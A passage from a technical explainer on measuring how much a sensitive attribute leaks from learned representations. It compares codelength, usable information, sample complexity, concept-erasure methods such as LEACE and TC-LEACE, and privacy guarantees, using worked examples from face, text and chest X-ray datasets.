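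The choice of encoder mattered much more on some datasets than on others. On stereotypical statements from StereoSet, the linear probe scored 0.99 with OpenAI's embedding models and 0.54 with XLNet. On the biographies, it scored at least 0.97 with every model family. The OpenAI models did best on most datasets, but with their vectors the probe did no better than chance at predicting dialect in tweets. Schröder and colleagues report scores by family rather than by vector size, so we can't tell from their results how much size contributed.

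The results offer some evidence that a probe with more weights needs more training data. The linear probe did slightly better than the network overall, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. The network's gains were clearest and most consistent on Jigsaw, the largest dataset, which has 10 to 20 times as many training examples as two similar datasets.

These experiments measured how well probes predict but did not measure codelength. A wider vector could improve a probe's final accuracy and still lengthen the code, if it adds more bits to the early blocks than it removes from the later ones.

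### Comparing vectors of different sizes

Eger and colleagues recommend comparing vectors of the same size and using both logistic regression and a neural network as probes. A developer who trains the encoders can choose a common size, but anyone comparing finished encoders has to convert their vectors to the same size.

Principal component analysis (PCA) shrinks a representation by keeping only the directions along which the vectors vary most, which can discard the information a probe needs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports an example in which probes had to identify which of ten languages a word came from, using language models' vectors. When the researchers kept the directions that accounted for 98% of the variance, the probes scored about 9% in the middle layers of several model families, below the 10%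 expected from guessing. On the discarded directions, they scored at least 99%. Two other families, OPT and XGLM, did not have this problem. If language were the sensitive attribute, PCA would have made some layers that reveal it look safe.

Random projection also loses information, although it doesn't favour high-variance directions. In the earlier example, where two groups differ by two standard deviations, projecting 4,096 numbers onto 768 random directions would reduce the difference to about 0.87 standard deviations if the noise were equal in all directions. The best possible accuracy would fall from 84% to 67%, but an attacker who has the original vector could still reach 84%.

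Researchers can also project the smaller vector to the size of the larger one, as *No Training Required* did with two trained encoders. If the projection is linear, a linear probe cannot do anything with the projected vector that it could not already do with the original. The two vectors being compared then have the same number of dimensions, but the projected one still varies in fewer directions.

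Tuning a penalty on the probe's weights leaves the vectors unchanged. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) penalises the sum of the squared weights and chooses the penalty's strength on a separate development set. This is fairer than using one fixed setting, as in *It's How You Ask*, because the same penalty per weight constrains a probe less when it has more weights.

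Tuning must follow the rules of the code, however. Picking the best of ten strengths after seeing all the labels adds log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, as picking the best of ten probes would. If Alice and Bob instead choose using only the labels already sent, they have too few in the first blocks to choose well. The penalty also makes the probe rely less on directions in which the vectors vary little, since these need large weights, so it can hide some of the same information that PCA does. Rescaling the vectors changes which directions are affected, and Eger and colleagues found that normalising the vectors could alter the ranking of encoders.

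Another remedy is to shuffle the labels among people and compute the codelength again. This control adds little to an accuracy score, but with codelength it measures how many extra bits come from overfitting. For example, 10,000 balanced binary labels take 10,000 bits to encode without a probe. If they take 11,500 bits with the probe after shuffling, overfitting has added 1,500 bits, and a wider vector would usually add more.

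The waste with shuffled labels may differ from the waste with real ones. Candès and Sur's result implies that real labels can be perfectly separable when shuffled ones are not, so an unpenalised probe may behave quite differently in the two runs. Tuning the penalty separately for each run doesn't solve this, because with shuffled labels it selects the strongest penalty available, which brings the codelength close to 10,000 bits at any vector size and leaves almost no waste to subtract. Reusing the penalty from the real run preserves the correction but can make it too large, because a penalty weak enough for a strong signal allows confident mistakes when there is no signal. Subtracting too much would overstate the leak, which is a safer error for a defender than understating it.

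## Can the scores be rescaled so that datasets compare?

Dividing a codelength by a suitable number removes some of the differences between datasets, but not all of them, because the score also depends on how many labels the probes had to learn from. Newer measures are meant to avoid this by fixing the attacker's tools or goal in advance.

### Bits per label and compression

The simplest correction is to divide the codelength by the number of labels. The result still falls as the dataset grows, because later labels usually take fewer bits than early ones. Whitney and colleagues published codelengths for identifying handwritten digits that show how large this effect can be:

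| Representation | Nats per label, 60 labels | Compression, 60 labels | Nats per label, 31,936 labels | Compression, 31,936 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 2.05 | 1.13 | 0.07 | 34.0 |
| Raw pixels | 2.46 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 14.7 |
| Autoencoder | 1.56 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 15.0 |

The two halves of the table differ only in the number of labels, yet the compression of the CIFAR-10 network's vectors rises from 1.13 on the small dataset to 34 on the large one. With 31,936 labels for both, the autoencoder leaks less than that network, but comparing the network on the small dataset with the autoencoder on the large one would suggest that the autoencoder leaks 13 times as much. Dividing by *n* can't undo the reversals in ranking either, because it divides every score on a dataset by the same number.

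Compression also corrects for the number of values an attribute can take, but it corrects for how often each value occurs only if the baseline is n H(Z) bits instead of the uniform code.

The block schedule limits how high compression can go. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, so the whole code takes at least t₁ log₂ K bits. Compression therefore can't exceed n / t₁. With the usual first block of 0.1% of the data, the limit is 1,000. Iskander and colleagues used a first block of 2%, which lowers the limit to 50. Their undefended BERT vectors for the biographies reached 30.81, so the code was 3.2% as long as the uniform one. If the units are consistent, the first block made up more than half of that code, and compression would probably have been much higher for the same vectors with a shorter first block.

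### The share of the ceiling

Maheshwari and colleagues report the MDL of a random baseline for each dataset, so the scores can also be corrected by dividing each MDL by this ceiling. The last column below gives the fraction of the gap between the undefended encoder and the ceiling that FEDERATE closes.

| Dataset | No defence | FEDERATE | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 49% | 73% | 48% |
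| Biographies | 66% | 97% | 92% |
| CelebA | 65% | 94% | 83% |
| Adult | 81% | 90% | 46% |

A ratio of two codelengths doesn't depend on their unit, which is useful here because the unit of these scores is uncertain. The ratio also cancels most of the effect of the number of labels and the entropy of the attribute. But these ratios don't rank the datasets by risk.

Doing nothing on Adult scores higher for hiding sex (81%) than FEDERATE does for hiding race on the tweets (73%), but that may be because the census features contain little information about sex. The encoders start from very different inputs. Each Adult record has nine features, while the tweets arrive as vectors from DeepMoji, a large network trained to predict emojis. Race and sentiment are also strongly correlated in the training tweets, which may shorten the code for race.

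The attackers also differ in how many people they learn from. The blocks end at the same percentages of each dataset, so if the codes cover the training records, the last probe learns from about 14,700 people on Adult and 128,000 on the biographies. More labels usually lower the share. In the earlier example with 2,000 bits of learning and 0.3 bits of remaining uncertainty per person, the share is 50% with 10,000 labels and 30% with a million, for the same vectors. Adult's 90% was therefore measured against a weaker attacker than the biographies' 97%. The researchers also gave the biographies a deeper encoder than the other datasets.

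Random variation adds to the problem. FEDERATE's MDL on Adult has a spread of 2.79 over five seeds, so the range within one spread of the average runs from 76% to 104% of the ceiling. The undefended encoder's score also falls in that range.

### Information that a family of probes can use

A different approach drops the codelength and asks how much a particular type of probe could learn from the vectors at best. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call this quantity predictive V-information. V is the set of probes the attacker may use, such as all logistic regressions. Each probe *f* receives either a vector or nothing, written ∅, and outputs a probability for each value of the attribute. The definition compares the lowest expected losses in the two cases:

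H_V(Z) = min E[ −log₂ f[∅](Z) ]

H_V(Z | R) = min E[ −log₂ f[R](Z) ]

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

Both minimums are taken over the probes in V. V must include probes that ignore the vector, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For an ordinary neural network that outputs probabilities, H_V(Z) is the entropy of the attribute, so V-information is that entropy minus the lowest loss such a network could reach.

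Processing data can increase V-information but not mutual information. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text, but a language model that can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this idea to representations, where a vector that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it.

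Reports of V-information scores should therefore name the probe family. Using Adult and two other datasets, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide an attribute from one family, then attacked them with the same family and with others. The families were a weighted vote among training vectors and networks with two or three layers. Attacks usually extracted the least information when the attacker used the same family as in training. In one case, a two-layer network reached an AUC of 0.857 on vectors trained to hide the attribute from the weighted vote.

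According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), this common scale of bits permits several comparisons, including between different datasets with the same V. This improves on codelength because V-information describes a population and the best probe in a family, so its definition doesn't include the number of labels, their order or the block schedule.

They do return when researchers estimate it. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that an estimate assumes the trained probe is the best one in V, and that the training and test data come from the same distribution. A probe with 1,000 labels will usually fall further short of the best probe than one with 100,000, so the smaller dataset will appear to leak less. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error when the same *n* examples serve for fitting and scoring. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

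4C + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

in nats, where C measures how well the probes can fit random noise and B is the largest size of any log-probability. Suppose the probes keep all probabilities between 1% and 99%, so that B is 4.6. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.01, the second term alone is 0.28 nats, or 0.40 bits. A million labels would reduce it to 0.04 bits, which is still about as large as the leak that FEDERATE's accuracy on the tweets guarantees. The theorem shows that estimates improve with data, but it is too loose to certify a comparison between well-defended encoders.

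Vectors of different sizes are also difficult to compare. A logistic regression on 64 numbers and one on 4,096 numbers are different sets of functions with different numbers of weights, even though they share a name. The researcher must decide whether to count them as "the same V".

Leaks of the same number of bits can also cause very different harms. If 1% of patients have a diagnosis, and a vector flags 1% of patients, half of them correctly, the vector carries about 0.025 bits about the diagnosis. A vector that lets a probe guess a balanced attribute with 59% accuracy carries about the same amount. But in the first case, a flagged patient's probability of having the diagnosis rises from 1% to 50%, which most people would consider a much more serious disclosure than a 59% accurate guess.

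Pointwise V-information separates these cases. For one person, it is

−log₂ g[∅](z) + log₂ g′[r](z)

where g is the best probe without the vector and g′ the best probe with it. A flagged patient who has the diagnosis scores log₂(0.5 / 0.01), or 5.6 bits. A correct guess about the balanced attribute scores about 0.25. The average over everyone is the V-information, so a developer who reports only the average hides the people at greatest risk. The score for one person can be negative, when the vector points to the wrong value.

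Usable information also has a conditional version, which measures what the vector adds to something the attacker already knows. In the X-ray example, it would measure how much the vector reveals about a chest tube beyond what the diagnosis already reveals. This would help with datasets like the tweets, where part of the apparent leak of race comes from sentiment.

### How many labelled people does an attacker need?

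Whitney and colleagues keep the loss curve but fix the loss instead of the number of labels. The researcher chooses a target loss ε and then measures what it takes to train a probe that reaches it. They propose two measures:

surplus description length = Σ [L(i) − ε]₊

ε sample complexity = the smallest *n* for which L(n) ≤ ε

L(*i*) is the expected loss of a probe trained on *i* labels, the sum has no upper limit, and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. On a graph of L(*i*) against *i*, surplus description length is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at ε, and the sample complexity is the number of labels at which the curve meets that line.

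With ε at 0.70 bits, vector A from the earlier worked example reaches the target loss with 1,000 labels, and its surplus is 100 × 0.30 + 900 × 0.25 = 255 bits. Vector B reaches it with at most 100 labels and has a surplus of 30 bits. Adding a million people to the dataset would lengthen both codes but wouldn't change these results, as long as the loss stays below the target.

In their experiments, Whitney and colleagues set ε to 0.1 nats. With 60 digit labels or 461 part-of-speech labels, no representation reached the target, and the method gave only lower bounds. MDL, by contrast, gives a ranking at any size. The results for the largest datasets were:

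| Task and representation | Surplus, nats | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, CIFAR-10 network | 261 | 3,395 |
| Digits, raw pixels | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Digits, autoencoder | More than 1,705 | More than 31,936 |
| Parts of speech, ELMo layer 0 | More than 40,883 | More than 474,838 |
| Parts of speech, ELMo layer 1 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| Parts of speech, ELMo layer 2 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

The autoencoder's surplus could still be higher or lower than that of the raw pixels. ELMo layer 2 reached the target only with the full dataset, but it may need somewhat less data, depending on which smaller sizes the researchers tried.

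Sample complexity is easier to interpret for privacy than any codelength, because it is the number of labelled people an attacker must find before the probe is good enough to be useful. A defender can compare it with the 20 to 100 labels that Song and Raghunathan's attackers would have for a two-valued attribute, or with the number of patients at a hospital. The target can also be an accuracy, which is easier to explain to someone outside the field.

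However, a single ε doesn't work for every attribute. A balanced attribute has an entropy of 1 bit, so a loss of 0.5 bits is a large leak. When the split is 90 to 10, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, so an attacker can get a loss below 0.5 bits just by learning the proportions. It is fairer to set ε a fixed amount below the entropy. If that amount is 0.1 bits per person, ε is 0.90 for the balanced attribute and 0.37 for the other.

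Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. In a privacy test, this would measure how many labels an attacker needs before the vector is as revealing as the original text. Many defended vectors would never reach that point, and for those an experiment could show only that the attacker needs more labels than were tested.

The choice of ε can also reverse a ranking, as the choice of *n* does for MDL. In the example of the noisy label and the 100-bit string, the noisy label has a loss of 0.469 bits. If ε is 0.5 bits, the noisy label is the more dangerous vector, because an attacker who knows the error rate needs no labels. If ε is 0.4 bits, an attacker can never reach that loss with the noisy label, but can reach it with the string after about 100 labels. The advantage of ε is that a defender can choose it by deciding how accurate a guess must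 be to do harm, whereas *n* is usually the size of whatever dataset was available.

The target must also lie above the lowest loss the probe can reach. If the target is the true remaining uncertainty, surplus description length is unbounded for logistic regression, even when the probe can represent the true probabilities. Whitney and colleagues call this version bounded, but by the classical approximation, the number of bits added by learning the weights keeps growing with the number of labels, *n*. For a vector of 768 numbers, every hundredfold increase in *n* would add about 2,550 bits.

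The same approximation shows how sample complexity depends on the size of the vector. For a probe with *k* weights, the extra loss on the next label is about k / (2n ln 2) bits, so coming within 0.01 bits of the best possible loss takes about 72 labels per weight, or roughly 4,700 labels for a vector of 64 numbers and 296,000 for one of 4,096. This dependence on size makes MDL scores hard to compare, but sample complexity should reflect it, because an attacker using that probe would need labels for more people. An attacker who shrank the vectors or penalised large weights might need far fewer.

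For that reason, the smallest requirement over several probes is the one to report. Even this figure could be too optimistic, because the loss curve averages over possible training sets, and an attacker who draws a good one may reach the target with fewer labels. The quick method for finding the crossing point could also make it too optimistic, since it assumes that more labels never make the probe worse, which can fail when a probe overfits.

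### Would excess description length suit leakage?

Surplus description length requires a target loss, and the best reachable loss is usually unknown. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length, which requires neither, as the online codelength minus *n* times the final probe's loss on new people. They prove that its expected value isn't negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. They also prove that, per label, it approaches the corresponding surplus as *n* grows if training finds a nearly optimal model. Their paper is about fine-tuning language models. They use theorems and simplified examples as evidence and leave experiments to a companion paper.

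Its purpose was to separate teaching a model something new from bringing out an ability it already has. A low value can mean that the labels contained nothing to learn, or that the model hardly needed them. For leakage, these are opposite outcomes. With 10,000 balanced labels and the blocks from the worked example, four vectors would score as follows:

| Vector | Codelength | Loss on new people | Excess |
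|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 10,000 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| States the attribute outright | 100 bits | 0.00 bits | 100 bits |
| B | 3,700 bits | 0.30 bits | 700 bits |
| A | 7,255 bits | 0.30 bits | 4,255 bits |

The vector that reveals everyone's attribute and the one that reveals no one's have almost the same excess description length, so excess description length can't be a leakage score by itself. It is informative alongside the loss on new people. The loss measures how much the attacker eventually learns, and the excess measures how many bits had to come from the attacker's labels.

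Donoway and colleagues also state that random labels give an expected excess of zero, which would make a convenient check. Their argument assumes that the final model's loss stays at that of a uniform guess, but probes trained on useless vectors are often overconfident, which breaks this assumption. Suppose the loss is 1.74 bits per label in the second block, 1.20 in the third and 1.10 after training on everyone. This gives a codelength of 12,466 bits and an excess of 1,466 bits, although the vectors contain no information about the attribute. Shuffling the labels would expose this problem.

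Dividing the excess by *n* or by the number of weights, as Donoway and colleagues do for some purposes, doesn't make datasets comparable either. If the model generalises perfectly, the excess per label shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The result also depends on the training procedure, so they advise keeping the procedure fixed across comparisons.

### Comparisons that hold

The safest comparison changes only the defence and keeps the people, attribute, split, probe, probe tuning, block schedule and vector size the same. If MDL then rises by more than it varies between seeds, the defence has made the attribute harder for that probe to learn. Even then, a method such as INLP removes directions from the vectors, so the probe has fewer useful weights to learn afterwards.

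Sharing a dataset doesn't make two scores comparable. Maheshwari and colleagues and Iskander and colleagues both applied INLP to biographies encoded with BERT and measured how well the result hid gender. Maheshwari and colleagues report an MDL that is 95% of the ceiling, a compression of about 1.05, while Iskander and colleagues report a compression of 7.76. Maheshwari and colleagues had first passed BERT's vectors through further layers trained to predict occupations, and they applied INLP just before the classifier's final layer. Iskander and colleagues applied it directly to BERT's vectors. The probes and schedules also differed. Because of these differences, neither figure is a general measure of how much gender leaks from the biographies after INLP.

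A claim that one dataset's vectors leak more than another's would need more control:

| What has to match | How to match it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's labels | End the blocks at fixed numbers of people, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, instead of percentages |
| The attribute's proportions | Draw samples with the same proportions from both datasets |
| The probe | Use the same types of probe and the same rule for tuning them |
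| The size of the vectors | Train encoders with equal output sizes |
| The link to the main task | Draw samples in which the attribute and the task label are unrelated |
| Repetition | Keep each person's records on one side of the split |

Samples matched to have equal proportions no longer resemble the population an attacker would face. To know the real risk, a developer also needs to measure leakage on the real proportions.

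Comparing datasets can take a lot of work, as Frey and Ethayarajh's study of the online marketplace Etsy shows. They measured how much usable information product listings from before and after ChatGPT's release contained about whether an AI model would select the product. They trained new models of the same type for each period and found an increase of 0.143 bits. They then repeated the analysis with other models and prompts, controlled for differences between products and sellers, and checked that regulated text, which sellers can't freely rewrite, showed no such change.

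Even in a matched comparison, a difference could come from either the encoder or the text. Separating their effects requires running each encoder on each dataset, as Schröder and colleagues did with their language models.

Published totals can show whether methods rank the same way on different datasets, which is a more modest claim than one about amounts. On all four of Maheshwari and colleagues' datasets, INLP, added noise and FEDERATE each had a higher average MDL than no defence. Comparing rankings doesn't require a bit on Adult to mean the same as a bit on the biographies.

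## Does a probe at chance level show that the attribute is protected?

A probe at chance level shows only that this probe, with this training data, couldn't find the attribute. A high MDL doesn't show that the attribute is protected either, for the same reason. If a probe can predict the attribute for new people, however, the vectors do reveal it. A proof of protection can cover more attackers than an experiment can, but some proofs cover only linear attackers, and others rest on assumptions that real data may not meet.

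### What a failed probe leaves open

The attribute's entropy minus a probe's loss is only a lower bound on the mutual information. Öztürk and colleagues derive the size of the gap. If *q* is the probe, then

H(Z) − loss(q) = I(Z; R) − D

where loss(q) is the probe's expected cross-entropy on new people. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the attribute, given the vector, and the probabilities the probe outputs. When the left-hand side is zero, I(Z; R) and D are equal. Both might be zero, or both might be 1 bit, which is everything there is to know about a balanced attribute.

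The same reasoning applies to codelength. The expected length of an online code for *n* labels is at least n H(Z | R), so

I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − L / n

apart from sampling error. For vector A in the earlier worked example, 7,255 bits for 10,000 balanced labels guarantee a leak of at least 0.27 bits per person. A codelength of 10,000 bits guarantees nothing. If each vector contained an encrypted copy of the attribute, the code would be that long too, and anyone with the key could read every label.

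Testing more kinds of probe strengthens the evidence that the attribute is protected, but can't rule out that an untested probe would recover it. Some defences therefore come with a proof, and it matters which attackers that proof covers.

### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (2023) gives a proof for linear predictors. A representation "linearly guards" an attribute if, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores the representation. Cross-entropy is convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two scores is never above the average of their losses.

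The paper proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same average vector. Suppose the averages for men and women are equal. Replacing each person's score with their group's average score can't raise the average of a convex loss. A linear predictor's average score for a group is its score on the group's average vector, so the replacement gives everyone the same score. The linear predictor therefore can't do better than the best predictor that ignores the vector. If the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to that constant predictor lowers its cross-entropy.

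The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, in mean squared distance. It works in three steps:

1. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. It finds the direction along which the group averages differ and removes each vector's component along it.
3. It undoes the rescaling.

For an attribute with two values, the steps combine into one formula:

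r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where μ is the average vector, Σ is the covariance matrix and δ is the difference between the group averages. Every vector moves along δ, and the average movements of the two groups differ by exactly δ, which closes the gap. In a vector of 768 numbers, LEACE removes one direction and leaves 767.

A representation can leak an attribute severely even when its average is the same for every group. For example, a vector might contain a single number that is 0 for every man, 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. The average is 0 for both men and women, so the vector linearly guards gender. But an attacker who guesses "woman" whenever the number exceeds 0.5 correctly classifies every man and 90% of women. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

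A model built on guarded vectors can also leak the attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that the predictions of a linear classifier with several classes can reveal a substantial amount about the erased attribute. Suppose each vector is a single number, which is 0 for men, −2 for half the women and 2 for the other half. The average is 0 for both men and women, but a linear classifier with three classes can put −2, 0 and 2 in different classes, so its predictions reveal everyone's gender.

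### A score of exactly 0.5

If a hospital applies LEACE to its vectors and then tests them by training a logistic regression on them, the test will always pass, as He et al. point out. LEACE makes the group averages equal, so no weights give a lower loss than ignoring the vector. Logistic loss is strictly convex, so a fully trained probe gives every patient the same score. AUROC counts each tied pair as half, so it is exactly 0.5. A neural network might still identify every patient's attribute from these vectors.

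To see how much LEACE leaves for such attackers, He and colleagues used photos of about 8,100 people from CelebA and computed vectors with four existing encoders. They chose 85 pairs of descriptions, with one of each pair as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute. They fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained attackers on the erased vectors of a second group, and tested them on a third. The ranges below cover the four encoders.

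| Attacker after LEACE | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear | New people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network | New people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The linear attackers did slightly better than chance on new people because LEACE equalises the averages of a sample, and the averages of the whole population differ a little from those. He and colleagues estimate that a linear attacker could reach an AUROC of roughly

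Φ( √( (d − 1) / (2 n p (1 − p)) ) )

at most. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *d* is the size of the vector, *n* is the number of people used to fit LEACE, and *p* is the share who have the attribute. With 768 numbers, 93,000 photos and an attribute found in 20% of them, this gives 0.56. The strength of the original leak doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger fitting sample would bring linear attackers closer to 0.5. It would not stop the neural networks.

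### What the task label already reveals

Even a nonlinear attacker's score can be misleading when the attribute is associated with the encoder's task. He and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax and chest tubes, using 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The presence of a chest tube is sensitive because it reveals past treatment.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
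| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

Of the patients with a tube, 88% have a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The difference, called β, is 0.77. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can give a score of 1 to patients with a pneumothorax and 0 to everyone else. The AUROC of this guess is

½ + |β| / 2

or 0.886. He and colleagues call it the imputation ceiling. It doesn't limit attackers in general, but no attacker can exceed it if the vector reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves an additional leak, while one below it proves nothing.

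To measure the additional leak, He and colleagues give the attacker both the diagnosis and the vector. They calculate AUROC separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax, then average the two values, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. A value above 0.5 means the vector contains information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't.

We could make the same distinction with codelength if Alice and Bob both had the diagnoses. The number of bits saved by adding the vectors would then measure only what the vectors contribute beyond the diagnoses.

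### Why the two protections conflict

He and colleagues prove that linear protection can't hide the tube both in the population as a whole and among patients with the same diagnosis if the vectors keep a linear signal for the task and β is not zero.

Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages g₁ in patients who have one and g₀ in patients who don't, whether or not they have a tube. Such a score has no average difference between tube and no-tube patients with the same diagnosis. But across all patients, the average for those with a tube minus the average for those without is

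β (g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness requires this to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score is useless for detecting a pneumothorax.

With g₁ = 1 and g₀ = 0, for example, the score averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. To make these averages equal while keeping the distance between the diagnoses, an eraser has to lower the score of every tube patient by 0.77 relative to other patients with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use the score to detect the tube. The shift also makes a treated pneumothorax look more like a healthy lung.

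The same conflict applies to a nonlinear eraser. If the vectors are completely independent of the tube but still useful for diagnosis, they must reveal something about the tube within at least one of the two diagnoses. A leak can remain even when β is zero. For example, if half the patients have a pneumothorax and, independently, half have a tube, a vector that encodes only whether a patient has exactly one of the two reveals nothing about the tube by itself. Combined with the diagnosis, it reveals the tube exactly.

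### The X-ray results

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the alternative from He and colleagues, removes the differences between tube and no-tube averages within each diagnosis but leaves the overall difference that comes from the diagnosis. It removes at most two directions from each vector. The hospital needs both labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply it to a new scan without knowing either.

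The results below are AUROCs for new patients, using vectors from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Each attack uses the better of a linear probe and a neural network, chosen on separate data, except in the row for the linear attacker.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
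| Tube, within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker still scores 0.771 at predicting the tube label within a diagnosis. Shuffling the tube labels within each diagnosis showed that chance would rarely produce more than 0.578. The vectors nevertheless pass two plausible audits. A linear probe on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5, and the attack from the vector alone scores 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886.

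An audit based only on the attack that uses just the vector would also rate TC-LEACE as leakier, at 0.857. When the diagnosis is held fixed, the two erasers leak almost the same amount, so the difference mostly reflects what the diagnosis already reveals.

LEACE greatly weakened the linear detector, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. The detector's AUROC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from X-rays with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the overall loss. The neural network lost little performance with either method, so LEACE had mainly prevented linear models from using the link between tube and diagnosis.

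Sampling error does not fully explain the leak within diagnoses. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same vectors they released, a linear attacker after LEACE still scored 0.564 on cases without a pneumothorax and 0.530 on cases with one. After TC-LEACE, the attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483, as the theory predicts.

Another published defence, post-hoc orthogonalisation, made the attribute easier to detect. It computes the difference between the average vectors of people with and without the attribute, then subtracts that difference from the vectors of those who have it. Part of the difference comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction moves patients with tubes away from others with the same diagnosis. Within diagnoses, a neural network's AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP, another medical encoder.

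The medical evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels, and only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax. The CelebA experiments give broader support for the finding about hidden leaks. After LEACE, attackers still scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within groups that shared the task label, keeping at least 91.5% of their original advantage over chance. The CelebA evidence for TC-LEACE is weaker. TC-LEACE reduced the linear detector's loss for strongly associated pairs, but the planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

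Neither eraser stops a neural network from recovering the attribute. He and colleagues therefore recommend either a nonlinear eraser with a within-task target, which they don't provide, or controls outside the vector, such as access restrictions.

### Proofs for nonlinear erasers

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that existing erasers remain vulnerable to nonlinear attackers. Its method, Obliviator, removes nonlinear dependence gradually, so developers can see how much usefulness is lost at each step. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* objects that methods of this kind offer limited guarantees, and that it's uncertain whether they remove an attribute or only make it harder to recover.

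Its alternative trains an encoder to produce an erased vector and a decoder to rebuild the original from that vector and the attribute. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the erased vector and the attribute. The paper proves that if the decoder rebuilds every original perfectly and the erased vector is exactly independent of the attribute, no other vector independent of the attribute could keep more information about the original.

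This proof assumes exact independence, which is what a defender wants to establish. The paper acknowledges that training on a finite sample may not achieve it, and checks its vectors with dependence tests and nonlinear probes. These checks also can detect dependence but can't prove independence.

The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping. The X-rays don't satisfy this assumption, because tubes and pneumothoraces tend to occur together. In the paper's simulation, a small departure from the assumption reduced performance only slightly, but the association in the X-rays is strong.

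### Other attributes

So far, the defender has named the attribute in advance. Under the broader security principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. For a shared vector, this would mean revealing only the task label. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove that under realistic conditions a useful vector can't meet this standard.

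They compare two attackers. One sees only the task label Y, and the other sees the label and the vector. A vector satisfies least privilege with parameter γ if, for every possible attribute S,

Pr[correct guess of S from R and Y] / Pr[correct guess of S from Y] ≤ 2^γ

Usefulness is defined similarly, as the factor by which the vector improves the best possible accuracy in guessing the task label. By the theorem, the vector can't satisfy least privilege with parameter γ if this factor is greater than 2^γ. Suppose a vector raises the best possible accuracy on a balanced task from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. Then, for any factor below 1.6, the vector improves the attacker's success on some attribute by more than that factor. The same trade-off holds when usefulness is measured by mutual information.

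The proof assumes that inputs and labels take finitely many values, and that every label has nonzero probability for every input. The second assumption is reasonable for subjective labels. Annotators may disagree about whether a person is smiling, so a vector that predicts what most of them would say reveals something that one annotator's label doesn't determine. If the input fully determines the label, the assumption fails, but one can simply send the label as the vector, which reveals nothing beyond the label itself.

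The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that it is gender, race or anything else people care about. Experiments suggest that the leaked attribute is often one people do care about. Stadler and colleagues trained networks on face photos with 12 attributes, using each attribute in turn as the task. For every task, at least one other attribute gave the attacker a larger gain than the network achieved on the task itself. For example, a network trained to recognise smiling revealed whether the dataset labelled the person as white. When they trained the network to hide the worst leak, the attacker could always find another attribute with a larger gain than the task's, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

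Accuracy and MDL both require labels for a chosen attribute, so even a well-measured probe score for gender is no evidence about age, health or any other untested attribute.

### A limit on every attacker

Differential privacy covers every attribute at once. An encoder M that adds random noise satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any output *o*,

Pr[M(x) = o] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) = o]

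This is *local* differential privacy because the noise is added on the user's device, before anyone else sees the vector. If ε is small, any two texts would produce a given vector with almost the same probability. For continuous noise, probability densities replace probabilities.

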